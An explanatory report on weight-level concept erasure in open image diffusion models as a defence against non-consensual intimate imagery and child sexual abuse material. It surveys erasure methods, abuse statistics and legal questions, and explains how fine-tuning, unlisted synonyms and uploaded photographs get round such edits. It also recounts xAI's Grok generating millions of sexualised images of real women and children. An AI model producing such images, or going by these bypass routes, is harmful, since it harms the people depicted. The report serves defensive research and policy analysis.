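# Should removing content from an image model's weights count as legal compliance?

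## Open image generators, abusive images and the compliance question

Text-to-image models are AI systems that produce pictures from written descriptions. Some companies keep their models on their own servers and let customers send requests. Others publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. People have used both kinds to make sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent. A developer can try to prevent this by editing the finished model so that it no longer produces, for example, nudity, children or a named person. Researchers call this edit concept erasure. A plainer name is weight-level removal, or removal for short.

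Lawmakers are asking more of the companies that build and distribute image models. When a developer gives a model away, removing content from its weights is one of the few precautions included in the file people download. It therefore matters whether a regulator, or a platform that hosts models, would accept removal as due diligence.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most recent image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers collect captioned images, often billions of them, and add varying amounts of random noise. A neural network then uses each noisy image and its caption to estimate the noise that was added. Whenever the estimate is off, the training software slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers. After enough rounds, the network can separate the noise from the picture for almost any caption that resembles those in the training set.

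Generation starts from pure noise. The network uses the prompt to estimate which part of the image is noise, and the software subtracts a fraction of that estimate. These steps repeat tens of times, with early rounds settling the rough layout and later ones filling in detail. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, write the whole process as x = M(p, z), where the model M takes a prompt p and initial noise z and returns an image x. The same prompt with different noise gives a different image. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open models, a text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, the denoising network cleans up a compressed version of the image, and an autoencoder expands the result to full size.

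The network's weights, or parameters, are its internal numbers. FLUX.2 dev, an open model from Black Forest Labs, has 32 billion of them, according to the company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026). What the model can depict is spread across these weights, so a developer can't remove nudity by deleting a folder of pictures. The developer has to change some of the weights until the model no longer produces the unwanted content.

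### What changes when the weights are public

With a closed model, every request passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can refuse a prompt, check the finished image, ban an account or replace the model. It can do none of this once someone has downloaded an open model. That person can run the model without the developer's knowledge and can fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of examples. People often save the result as an adapter, a small file of extra parameters that changes what the model produces. Creţu and colleagues say such a change takes under an hour on a small graphics processor. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that a developer who discovers a flaw after release cannot withdraw every copy.

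Creţu and colleagues express the difference as a sum. Let t₁ be the time someone needs to alter the model, t₂ the time to generate and check one image, and Q the number of attempts needed for a chosen chance of success. The abuser's total time is t₁ + t₂ × Q, and the safeguard holds against that abuser if the total exceeds a limit the developer sets. The researchers suggest 20 years as an example. If one attempt succeeds with probability r, then n independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. So a model that yields the forbidden image once in a hundred tries gives a 95 percent chance of at least one success within 299 tries, which take about 25 minutes at five seconds each. A company can notice and interrupt such a run on its own service, but nobody can interrupt it on a home computer. The researchers therefore want defences that make Q very large for closed models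 and t₁ large for open ones, so that altering an open model takes about as much effort as training a new one.

### Two kinds of abusive image

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of an identifiable person, made or shared without that person's consent. Image models can create it from an ordinary photograph, so the person need never have posed for such an image. When Black Forest Labs commissioned tests of its models, human labellers looked for a person in a state of undress whom they could identify from the prompt, the input picture or general knowledge. They could only mark an image as potential NCII, because a picture doesn't show whether the person consented.

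Most countries define child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in law, but their definitions differ. US federal law covers visual depictions of sexually explicit conduct involving anyone under 18. In the UK, a synthetic image that nobody could tell from a photograph has the same status as a photograph, according to *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British charity that finds such material online and has it taken down. A separate UK statute covers drawings, cartoons and obviously computer-made pictures. Not every EU member state has made synthetic material illegal yet, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*.

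The US definition requires both a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct, and image models are good at combining concepts. Creţu and colleagues warn that a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may combine the two, even if the training set contains no images of abuse. A developer who removes only known CSAM from the training set has therefore not dealt with this risk.

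### Four places for a safeguard

A developer can place a safeguard in the training data, in the weights, in a runtime filter or in a hosted service. Black Forest Labs reports using all four. The company filters nude and pornographic pictures and known CSAM out of the training set. It then fine-tunes the model in several rounds to suppress certain concepts, which is weight-level removal in a broad sense. It also supplies runtime filters, which are separate software that checks prompts or finished images. On its hosted service, it filters a wider range of content and reports to the US child-protection clearing house.

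Someone who runs the model at home can leave out the runtime filter, since the model works without it, and the hosted service's controls don't come with the download. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 in August 2022 with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual images, but Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that these measures were not a substantial barrier. They regard usage terms for an open-weight model as effectively unenforceable. Black Forest Labs calls its own licences enforceable, which may be true against a registered business but is less plausible against an anonymous person running the model at home.

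Whatever a developer builds into a model's weights stays there until somebody changes it. In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, trained on data filtered for adult content. Kamachee and colleagues later used three explicit search terms to search Civitai, the most popular host for models that specialise in sexual images. They found 128 results for the 2.x models, against at least 179,345 for the 1.x models and 300,000 for SDXL, a later release that appears to have been trained on less filtered data. This is a correlation, and changes in design or users' preferences may explain part of the gap. The filtering was also incomplete, since other researchers later obtained explicit images from the 2.x models. Still, a difference of more than a thousandfold suggests that what a model does straight after download has a large effect on what people use it for.

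Like removal, training-data filtering stays in effect after a model is downloaded. But the developer has to find the images and filter them out before training begins. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automated ways of detecting children in captioned pictures, and the best caught 94 percent, which would leave millions of images of children in a set of billions. Their filtered models also became worse at depicting innocent subjects such as playgrounds. Removal works on a finished model, costs far less than retraining, and lets a developer respond to a problem that testers find shortly before release. Black Forest Labs says its post-training work cut vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier versions of the same models, in outside tests of nearly 4,000 prompts. Those tests did not measure what happens after someone else fine-tunes the model.

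The practical case for removal is thus fairly narrow. Once training is over, it is the only one of the four that a home user cannot drop just by not running it. Few developers seem to have acted on this. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for ten popular open-weight video models and found no mention of post-training suppression, although some developers may have done such work without reporting it.

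### How much abusive imagery there is

In 2025, IWF analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The charity's newest figures cover only still images, with 6,310 found in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). These numbers depend on where the analysts look and what the public reports to them, and AI material remains a comparatively small part of what they handle, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026).

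American figures are larger and harder to interpret. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports from the public and from online companies. It received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. For 2025, NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gave a total of 1.5 million, but Amazon had submitted 1.1 million of those with no information that anyone could act on. NCMEC's *Generative AI* now gives a total of more than 400,000, roughly 2 percent of the 21.3 million reports of all kinds in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Only about 7,000 of the AI-related reports concerned users who had generated or possessed synthetic CSAM. About 30,000 more concerned attempts to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt, and more than 12,000 concerned abuse images that companies had found in training data.

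There is no comparable hotline count for NCII, and the best figures again concern children. A UNICEF study across 11 countries estimated that at least 1.2 million children had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in 2025. In the UK, children made 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about nude or sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those UK images may have been made without AI.

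None of these counts shows which model produced an image, so nobody can use them to work out what share of the material even a perfect removal would have prevented. The IWF thinks the open video models of 2025 may have contributed to the rise in videos, and its analysts saw offenders start using them immediately.

### The Grok episode

The largest known burst of such images came from a closed service. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. In late December 2025 users began asking it to undress the women and children in real photographs or put them in bikinis, and the account posted the results. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, against 311,762 in the nine days before. They ran two AI classifiers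 over 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million showed women in a sexualised way. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 images and estimated that just over three million were sexualised, including about 23,000 of children. Its definition included images of people in swimwear and underwear, so its total is not a count of NCII or CSAM as legally defined.

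Britain, India, Malaysia, the United States and the European Commission opened investigations. On 7 May 2026 EU legislators provisionally agreed to ban AI systems that make such images, with effect from 2 December. Heinz and Batista Cabanas describe the Grok scandal as part of the background in *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual ‘nudifier apps’*. Michael McNamara, an MEP who helped steer the bill, told them that there was a wider gap in the law on deepfakes. In Britain some of the legislation was under way before the scandal. IWF (2025) had already welcomed a government plan to let approved bodies test whether models can produce abuse images without committing an offence themselves. The scandal gave lawmakers a vivid example and a reason to act quickly, and it influenced the remedy they had in mind.

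In that picture, a company stands between the user and the model. X restricted image generation to paying users on 8 January, and the following week it barred requests to its Grok account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Sergey Lagodinsky, another member of the European Parliament, described the ban's effect in similar terms: "Platforms would restrict access to certain prompts and to certain conduct". The developer of an open-weight model no longer stands between the user and the model once the weights are released. Legislators did not write these rules chiefly with open weights in mind, so a regulator who applies them to the removal of content from a model's weights will have to interpret them.

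### An example release and three meanings of compliance

Suppose a developer trains an image model, removes nudity from its weights and publishes the file. A host, meaning a platform that stores and distributes models for others, makes it available for download. A third party fine-tunes the model on sexual images and uploads the altered version. A user then downloads that version and makes a nude picture of a classmate. This is the example release, and its chain of developer, host, modifier and user follows the supply chain that Kamachee and colleagues describe. The chain can be longer, because people modify models repeatedly and build "undressing" apps on top of them, or shorter, when the modifier and user are the same person. The same researchers identify fine-tuned derivatives, rather than the original releases, as a major contributor to misuse.

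When the classmate complains and an authority turns to the developer, the developer will point to the removal. Its legal effect depends on how much credit the law gives it. With full credit, removing the content to the required standard would by itself fulfil the developer's duty, whatever the modifier did afterwards. Lawyers call this kind of rule a safe harbour. With partial credit, the authority would weigh the removal alongside other facts, such as how the developer filtered the training data, whether it tested the model after fine-tuning and how it answered complaints, and could still find a breach. With no credit, the removal would carry no legal weight because the duty concerns something else, such as how quickly a website takes down a picture after the victim reports it.

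The same edit to a model's weights can count differently toward compliance depending on the actor and the duty. For example, a regulator might give the developer partial credit for the original file but give the host none if the host's duty concerns the altered version it also distributes.

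## How content is removed from a model's weights

The developer in the example release has a finished model that can draw nude people and wants to publish one that can't. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time, according to *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023). Editing the weights of an existing model takes between a few seconds and a few hours.

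*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines a successful edit by two limits. When someone asks for the unwanted content, the model should produce it with a probability no higher than δ, a small number the developer chooses. On other prompts, the edited model's pictures should stay within a chosen distance of the original model's. The difficulty is meeting both conditions at once, since a developer could remove the unwanted content entirely by ruining the model.

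*Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes concept erasure from machine unlearning, which tries to undo the influence of particular training examples, for instance after a privacy request. Concept erasure suppresses an idea, whichever images the model learned it from. A developer who erases nudity from a model therefore can't also claim to have removed the influence of a particular person's photographs.

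### Fine-tuning against a concept

Many later methods are based on Erased Stable Diffusion, which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues published in 2023. It adapts classifier-free guidance, a calculation that image generators already use to follow prompts closely. At each step of generating an image, the network estimates the noise twice, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty prompt. The difference between the two estimates is the prompt's effect. To make the picture match the prompt more closely, the software multiplies this difference by a number greater than one and adds the result to the empty-prompt estimate.

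Erased Stable Diffusion reverses the sign and trains the result into the weights. The training target is:

ε′(xₜ, c, t) ← ε(xₜ, t) − η [ε(xₜ, c, t) − ε(xₜ, t)]

xₜ is a partly denoised picture, t is the step it has reached, and c is a short text naming the concept, such as "nudity". ε is the noise estimate of the original model, whose weights stay frozen, and ε′ is the estimate of a copy being trained. Where c is missing, the prompt is empty. The term in square brackets is the change the concept makes to the estimate, and η sets how far training moves the copy's estimate in the opposite direction. Suppose the frozen model estimates 0.2 at one point in the picture with an empty prompt and 0.5 with "nudity". The concept adds 0.3, so with η at 1 the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1.

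The training software first uses the copy to produce a partly denoised picture from the concept's name. It then runs the frozen model on that picture twice, computes the target, and adjusts the copy's weights to bring its estimate closer to the target. Gandikota and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times. The developer supplies only the model and a phrase, and gets back a file of the same size that ordinary software can load. The developer doesn't have to collect examples of the unwanted content, which helps if possessing them is a crime, but the software still generates partly denoised pictures from the concept's name.

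The developer must also choose which weights to train. Cross-attention layers let the prompt influence the image. Training only these layers ties the removal to particular words, which suits a named painter's style. Other layers contribute to how a thing looks even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Gandikota and colleagues recommend training these other layers to remove nudity, because a model can produce a nude image from a prompt with no sexual words.

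*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a related approach, *concept ablation*, which pairs the unwanted concept with a broader category, or anchor. The training target is the frozen model's estimate for the anchor, so a request for one painter's style might produce a generic painting. In both approaches, stronger removal can damage other pictures. *Obliviate* (2026) applies reversed guidance to autoregressive image models, which build a picture piece by piece instead of denoising it. Raising η generally strengthened the removal, but image quality fell sharply on one of the models.

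Gandikota and colleagues claimed in 2023 that users could not circumvent their edit even with access to the weights. They were right that the edited model has no separate filter to switch off. But their training target covers only the model's behavior at release and does not make the weights resistant to further training. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) reports that researchers still focus on how well a method removes a concept and preserves everything else, and have paid limited attention to whether the removal lasts.

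### Calculating new weights directly

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights through many small corrections. A closed-form method instead calculates the new weights with a single formula. The one in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) takes less than a minute.

The formula applies to the cross-attention layers. The text encoder represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers), and each cross-attention layer multiplies that vector by two matrices (tables of weights). One produces a key, which the network compares with every region of the unfinished picture to determine where the word applies. The other produces a value, which determines what the word contributes there. If the developer changes these matrices, the same word can lead to a different picture.

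Let W₀ be one of the original matrices and W its replacement. The developer lists the concepts to erase, with vectors cᵢ, and gives each a destination dᵢ. For nudity, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues use the empty prompt as the destination. The developer also lists concepts to preserve, with vectors pⱼ. The calculation then finds the W that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ ‖W cᵢ − W₀ dᵢ‖² + Σⱼ ‖W pⱼ − W₀ pⱼ‖²

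The double bars measure the length of a vector, so each term is a squared error. The sum over i is small when the new matrix treats an erased concept as the old one treated its destination. The sum over j is small when preserved concepts come out as before. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to scattered points, and it has an exact solution:

W = (Σᵢ W₀dᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ W₀pⱼpⱼᵀ) (Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ pⱼpⱼᵀ)⁻¹

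The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, and the raised −1 means the inverse of a matrix. Some versions add a term that limits the overall change and guarantees that the inverse exists. *Empty SPACE* (2026) includes this term and also makes the edited matrix sparse, meaning that many of its entries are zero.

### A worked example with two numbers per word

Real word vectors have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show what the formula does. Let W₀ be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The developer wants to erase (1, 0) by sending it to (0, 0), and to preserve (0.6, 0.8). The first entry measures the unwanted content. The preserved concept contains some of it too, just as an innocent phrase about swimming has some overlap with nudity.

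The erased concept's destination is zero, so the left-hand bracket of the solution contains only the preserved concept's product with itself, a matrix with rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Adding the erased concept's product with itself gives the matrix to invert, with rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Its inverse has rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125). Multiplying the left-hand bracket by this inverse gives the new W, with rows (0, 0.75) and (0, 1).

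This matrix turns any vector (x, y) into (0.75y, y). It sends (1, 0) to (0, 0) and leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged, so the edit meets both demands exactly. If a user types a near-synonym that the developer didn't list, with the vector (0.8, 0.6), the matrix turns it into (0.45, 0.6). The unwanted part falls from 0.8 to 0.45, so more than half of it remains.

The near-synonym brings back some of the unwanted content because the edit discards x and rebuilds the left-hand number from y, using the proportion that the preserved concept needs. The same happens with any unlisted word that resembles the preserved concept. Testing only the listed word would make the removal look perfect. The 56 percent figure doesn't predict how many pictures would be explicit, since later layers can amplify or dampen what remains.

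Listing the near-synonym for removal as well only partly works, because a matrix this small can't meet all three requirements, and least squares spreads the error among them. If the developer tries to send both (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) to zero, the near-synonym still keeps a third of its unwanted part, while the preserved concept shrinks from (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.40, 0.53). Real models have far larger matrices, but their developers also have far more words to list, and the words closest to nudity include many that artists, doctors and clothes shops use.

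Zhang and colleagues tackle the damage to preserved concepts. They point out that a least-squares edit can disturb concepts the developer asked to keep, just as a best-fit line need not pass through any of the points. Their method replaces the single calculation with two projections, each of which finds the closest match to a vector within a permitted set.

The method first chooses the destination d by projecting the unwanted concept onto the space spanned by a set of safe concepts, which retains whatever the concept shares with them. It then looks for a change ΔW that has no effect on any preserved concept. If the columns of P are the preserved vectors, the condition is ΔW P = 0. Let the columns of U be perpendicular directions of length one that together cover everything at right angles to the preserved vectors, and let x = Uᵀc be the part of the unwanted concept that lies along them. The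 change is then:

ΔW = W₀(d − c) xᵀUᵀ / ‖x‖²

In the example with one erased concept, one preserved concept and zero as the destination, this gives the same matrix as before. When the near-synonym is also on the list, the preserved concept now stays exactly at (0.6, 0.8), but the near-synonym keeps about half of its unwanted part instead of a third. The constraint protects what the developer wants to keep but makes the removal less complete. If the unwanted concept is a mixture of preserved ones, x is zero and no permitted change can remove it.

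The protection is slightly imperfect in Stable Diffusion because the model adds information about each word's position to its vector. The edit takes seconds and also works on Black Forest Labs' Flux, where Zhang and colleagues apply it to the layers that first turn words into vectors. They mainly test it on everyday objects and painters' styles, which may be easier to isolate than nudity.

### Removing many concepts at once

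A developer who wants to protect named people needs to remove a long list of names. In 2024, *MACE*, by Lu, Wang and colleagues, extended removal to as many as 100 concepts by combining the closed-form approach with fine-tuning. It began with a problem that many earlier methods had ignored. A text encoder mixes information across the prompt, so the vectors for the other words in "a photo of the airplane" carry traces of the airplane. Those traces can be enough to produce an airplane even if the word "airplane" has no effect.

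MACE deals with the traces by using least squares to give each neighbouring word the key and value it would have in a harmless version of the prompt, such as one with "sky" in place of "airplane". It then trains a separate adapter for each concept using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which stores a change to a weight matrix as the product of two much thinner matrices. The software generates eight pictures of the concept for training and marks where the object appears. Training weakens the connection between the concept's words and those regions. Generating these pictures could itself be a crime if the concept is child sexual abuse material.

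The adapter's training concentrates on the later stages of denoising. When a model draws the actor Paul Walker, the early stages determine only that there will be a face, so changing those stages would also affect images of other people called Paul. Finally, MACE uses least squares again to find one set of weights that reproduces each adapter's effect on its own concept and preserves how the model responds to ordinary captions. Averaging the adapters instead made them interfere with one another. Even with the least-squares step, the balance between removing some celebrities and keeping others worsened as the number to remove grew from 10 to 100.

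MACE uses adapters to remove content, then merges them into the model's weights, so the published model has no separate part for a user to leave out. Other methods keep the add-on separate and leave the original weights intact, although both kinds of release can produce identical pictures on the developer's machine.

### Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and other newer models

Most of these techniques were developed when Stable Diffusion used a U-Net, a network that shrinks the picture and enlarges it again, and took in the prompt through cross-attention. *EraseAnything++* (2026) describes the move to transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux use transformers that process words and pieces of the picture together and update the representation of the prompt at every layer. They also predict a velocity (the direction in which the picture should move at each step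 from noise to image) instead of noise.

Researchers disagree about how much of the older work carries over. Zhang and colleagues left Erased Stable Diffusion out of their Flux experiments, judging it incompatible because it works on noise predictions. But in *GEM*, Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026) write the same target with velocities instead of noise estimates, so the arithmetic transfers. However, they find that the few existing adaptations either fail to erase harmful content reliably or remove too much. Their own method, GEM, uses a frozen copy of the model as a teacher and trains the model towards a safe alternative and away from the unwanted concept. It trains at the stages of generation that most influence the result, and runs more than four times as fast as earlier iterative methods.

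EraseAnything, an earlier method for Flux, trains low-rank adapters, and *EraseAnything++* extends the work to video with the open model Open-Sora. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) edits one of the text encoders instead of the image network, and a developer can then move the edited encoder to Flux without further training. The edited encoder roughly halved the nudity that Flux produced. Some of the remaining nudity may come from Flux's second text encoder, which the edit doesn't change.

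In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) looked for a part that the newest architectures share. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and the autoregressive model Infinity, the prompt passes through a narrow layer between the text encoder and the image network. Their method, BLOCK, replaces this layer with a transcoder, a small network trained to give the same outputs in a form that is easier to separate into parts. The transcoder represents each piece of text with only 32 active features from a large set. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing.

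To build the transcoder, the researchers ran 17,600 prompts through the text encoder and recorded the original layer's outputs. They then trained the transcoder to reproduce those outputs, which took about 10 to 100 minutes depending on the model. Removing a concept then takes about a second. The software finds the features that the concept's words activate, pairs them with the features that an empty prompt activates, and rewrites the outgoing weights of the concept's features. When someone later types the concept, its features together produce almost exactly the same output as an empty prompt.

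BLOCK never has to train the large image network. Removing concepts one after another gives the same result as removing them together, whereas errors accumulate with older closed-form edits. But the method still starts from the concept's words, so a wording that activates different features could still produce the removed content, and a harmless word that shares some of the rewritten features could lose part of its meaning. The main experiments again concern styles and objects, although Kumar and colleagues also report a reduction in nudity on Flux.

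### Controls that leave the weights alone

Researchers also use the term "concept erasure" for techniques that don't alter the model. Safe Latent Diffusion, one of the best known, uses much the same reversed guidance as Erased Stable Diffusion, but applies it while the model makes a picture. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that the method subtracts an extra term from the noise estimate when the picture is heading towards unsafe content. For newer models, *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a counterpart that corrects the velocity at each step when it points towards the unwanted concept.

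The calculation runs in the software around the model and leaves the downloaded weights unchanged. Grebe and colleagues note that users of an open model can switch such controls off, so for compliance purposes they belong with runtime filters, even when a paper's title describes them as erasure.

Separate add-ons have the same weakness. One method, SAeUron, attaches modules that detect and block features inside the image network, and removing them restores the original model. Labels in the literature are not a safe guide to which methods are permanent. Kumar and colleagues mark a similar method, Receler, as permanent in their summary table but describe it as removable in their text. A more dependable check is to load the published weights in standard software, with nothing else attached, and see whether the concept is still missing.

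BLOCK would pass that check, because its transcoder replaces a layer that the model needs in order to run. Nobody can simply detach the new layer, but someone with full access to the weights can alter it like any other, so Kumar and colleagues go too far when they call the change non-removable even for such a person. The unedited versions of the models they used are already public, so a user can also download one of those instead. An edit of this kind is most useful when the developer makes it before the first release.

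### Broken links and lost abilities

A model that no longer draws a thing on request may have lost the ability to draw it, or only the connection between the request and the picture. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) calls the lost ability "destruction-based removal" and the broken connection "guidance-based avoidance". In destruction-based removal, the prompt still steers the model in the same direction as before, but the model has become unlikely to produce the thing and draws something similar instead.

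Closed-form edits change what a word contributes to the picture but leave most of what the model uses to draw the concept untouched. MACE's adapters and BLOCK also act on how text influences the picture, so the same description broadly fits them. Erased Stable Diffusion is harder to classify. Its mathematics is derived from the goal of making pictures of the concept less probable, and the version for nudity changes layers that don't depend directly on the prompt. But the training target applies only when the concept's name is in the prompt, and in tests by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, both versions behaved more like avoidance.

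Other methods try to remove the ability itself. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training so that the model gets worse at reproducing the concept. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model to reproduce the concept better, measures how the copy's weights changed, and moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for inputs that still evoke the concept and trains the model against those too. Results for both STEREO and the task-vector method varied with the test, so the two categories are better seen as ends of a scale.

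To tell the difference, the researchers had an unedited model begin a picture of the erased concept and the edited model finish it. When the unedited model had done only the first 5 of 50 steps, a classifier still recognised the erased concept in 43 percent of pictures after Unified Concept Editing, against 1 percent after gradient ascent. But gradient ascent did much more harm to unrelated concepts, which the classifier recognised in 52 percent of pictures, compared with 75 percent after Unified Concept Editing. These tests covered ten objects and three art styles on an old version of Stable Diffusion, so the percentages don't transfer to nudity.

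The distinction still matters for the classmate in the example release. If the user starts from a photograph of the classmate, the photograph supplies a body, a pose and a setting without any text. Disconnecting only the word "nude" leaves the model's ability to continue such a picture largely intact. Removing the ability itself may protect the classmate better, but the model risks drawing ordinary bodies badly.

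## Where removable concepts and legal categories differ

Researchers often present removal as a way to keep a model's output lawful. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) introduces a method for erasing concepts such as sexual content and celebrity faces, and suggests that it helps generated content meet "ethical and legal standards". Yet most pictures of celebrities and many sexual images are lawful. The law forbids sexual images of children and of people who didn't agree to them. A developer can't directly specify either category in a weight edit.

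### Why an edit can't target consent

Creţu and colleagues define a concept as a property with a yes-or-no test that takes only the image as input. "Wearing glasses" fits this definition and "nude" fits it fairly well, but "non-consensual" doesn't. Suppose an actor agrees to let a studio generate a nude scene of her, and a stranger generates the same scene without asking. The two files could be identical, so any test based only on the image would give the same result for both, even though only the stranger's is NCII.

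The prompt doesn't establish whether the person depicted consented, since a user can type anything. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* argues that consent should be free, informed, explicit and specific to a context. On that view, someone who agrees to one picture for one purpose hasn't agreed to the next, and may decide about it years after the developer has set the weights and released the model. The group also wants mandatory consent requests for depictions of real people. A hosted service could build these into its website, but someone running a downloaded model could skip them.

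The developer therefore has to remove something broader that is visible in the picture, either nudity or recognisable people. Rochman (2025), in *“Unwilling Avatars” revisited*, presumes that some explicit deepfakes are consensual and analyses only those that aren't, but an edit to the model can't separate the two. Removing nudity blocks the consenting actor's scene and nude pictures of invented people as well as the deepfake of the classmate. AlgorithmWatch would not apply the consent rule to invented people.

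A developer could answer that "a nude picture of a real person" is close enough to the legal category because people rarely consent to such pictures. That may be right, but the concept still combines nudity with real people, and combinations are hard to remove.

### Combining lawful concepts

CSAM is the clearest case, since pictures of children are lawful on their own, as is pornography made by and for adults in many countries. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) gives the example of a model that has learned "avocado" and "chair" and can draw an avocado chair that was never in its training data. Roughly, the network has learned how each word should change a picture and can apply both changes at once.

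In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on simple shapes to test whether they could draw pairs of shape and colour they had not seen. Four shapes and eight colours make 32 possible pairs. Models trained on only 11 of them drew the right shape for 93 percent of unseen pairs and the right colour for 95 percent. With three-quarters of the pairs in training, both figures reached 100 percent. The variety of the training examples helped more than their number. In a related experiment, accuracy on new pairs was near 40 percent when each shape had appeared in about two colours, and 100 percent when it had appeared in six or more.

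Some combinations failed: models asked for a particular number of a particular shape got the shape right only about a tenth of the time, often because they drew the objects touching. Coloured shapes are also much simpler than people, so a commercial model's behaviour can't be predicted from these percentages. But children and nude adults each appear in web-scale training sets in many settings, poses and styles, and that kind of variety made combination easier in the experiment. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) similarly describes many new requests to large models as unseen combinations of familiar elements.

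Ideally, a developer would remove only the combination and keep both parts. Closed-form editing shows the difficulty. Let *a* and *b* be the vectors for two lawful concepts, and suppose the text encoder represents their combination as *a* + *b*. If the new matrix W treats each part as the old matrix W₀ did, then W*a* = W₀*a* and W*b* = W₀*b*. It follows that:

W(*a* + *b*) = W*a* + W*b* = W₀(*a* + *b*)

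The edit has preserved the combination along with its parts. Real encoders do more than add vectors, and fine-tuning changes more than one matrix, so a developer may be able to weaken the combination without losing both parts entirely. But to be confident of blocking the combination, the developer has to give up at least one part.

Creţu and colleagues chose to remove children rather than sexually explicit content, because "person under 18" is a narrower and clearer category than "sexually explicit conduct". But a model has no sharp boundary at 18. They trained models on data that software had stripped of most pictures of children, then asked for a child wearing glasses, a harmless stand-in for CSAM. Among the pictures that people still judged to show such a child, the average apparent age rose from about seven and a half to about 15, an age at which a person is still legally a child.

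### Three things a developer could remove

The broadest option is to remove people. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model whose developers filtered every person out of the training data and then couldn't prompt it to draw anyone. This protects against both kinds of abusive image, but few customers want an image generator that can't draw people. Each narrower option leaves a gap in that protection.

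| What the developer removes | What this blocks if it works | What it leaves | Lawful uses it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Nude pictures of adults and children, real or invented | Sexualised pictures of people in underwear or swimwear | Life drawing, art history, anatomy, breastfeeding guides |
| Children | New pictures of children, and so one component of CSAM | NCII of adults; children whose photographs the user supplies | Family pictures, schoolbooks, toy advertising, paediatric guides |
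| Named people | Pictures requested by a well-known person's name | Private individuals; anyone in an uploaded photograph | Satire, news illustration, biography, history teaching |

Removing nudity is the only choice that addresses both NCII and CSAM, but it wouldn't have prevented the bikini pictures in the Grok episode. A developer could also remove swimwear and underwear, but the model would then lose the ability to generate holiday pictures and clothing catalogues.

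Removing names from an image model protects well-known people, but a model that has never learned a person's name has no name to remove. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos from an anonymous message board over 41 days and found that 55.8 percent showed people who weren't celebrities. Earlier studies had put the figure at 4.7 percent. Part of the gap arises because one site central to the earlier work allowed only celebrity targets. The software that sorted celebrities from everyone else was also only 88 percent accurate in a check of 100 images. Still, requests for non-celebrities outnumbered requests for celebrities by nearly three to one.

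### Uploaded photographs

The classmate in the example release is one of these private individuals, whose likeness comes from a photograph the user supplies. *BODYBENCH* (2026), which evaluates defences against this abuse, reports that many such systems keep the face and surroundings from the photograph and generate only a new body. Removing every name from the model would therefore make no difference, but removing nudity would at least affect the body, which the model has to generate.

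But most removal methods work through words, and words matter less in image editing. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, traced how information moves through two Flux models. With text alone, the prompt had most of its influence in the first three steps of generation. When the user also supplied a picture, it dominated most of the process, and the written instruction had less influence.

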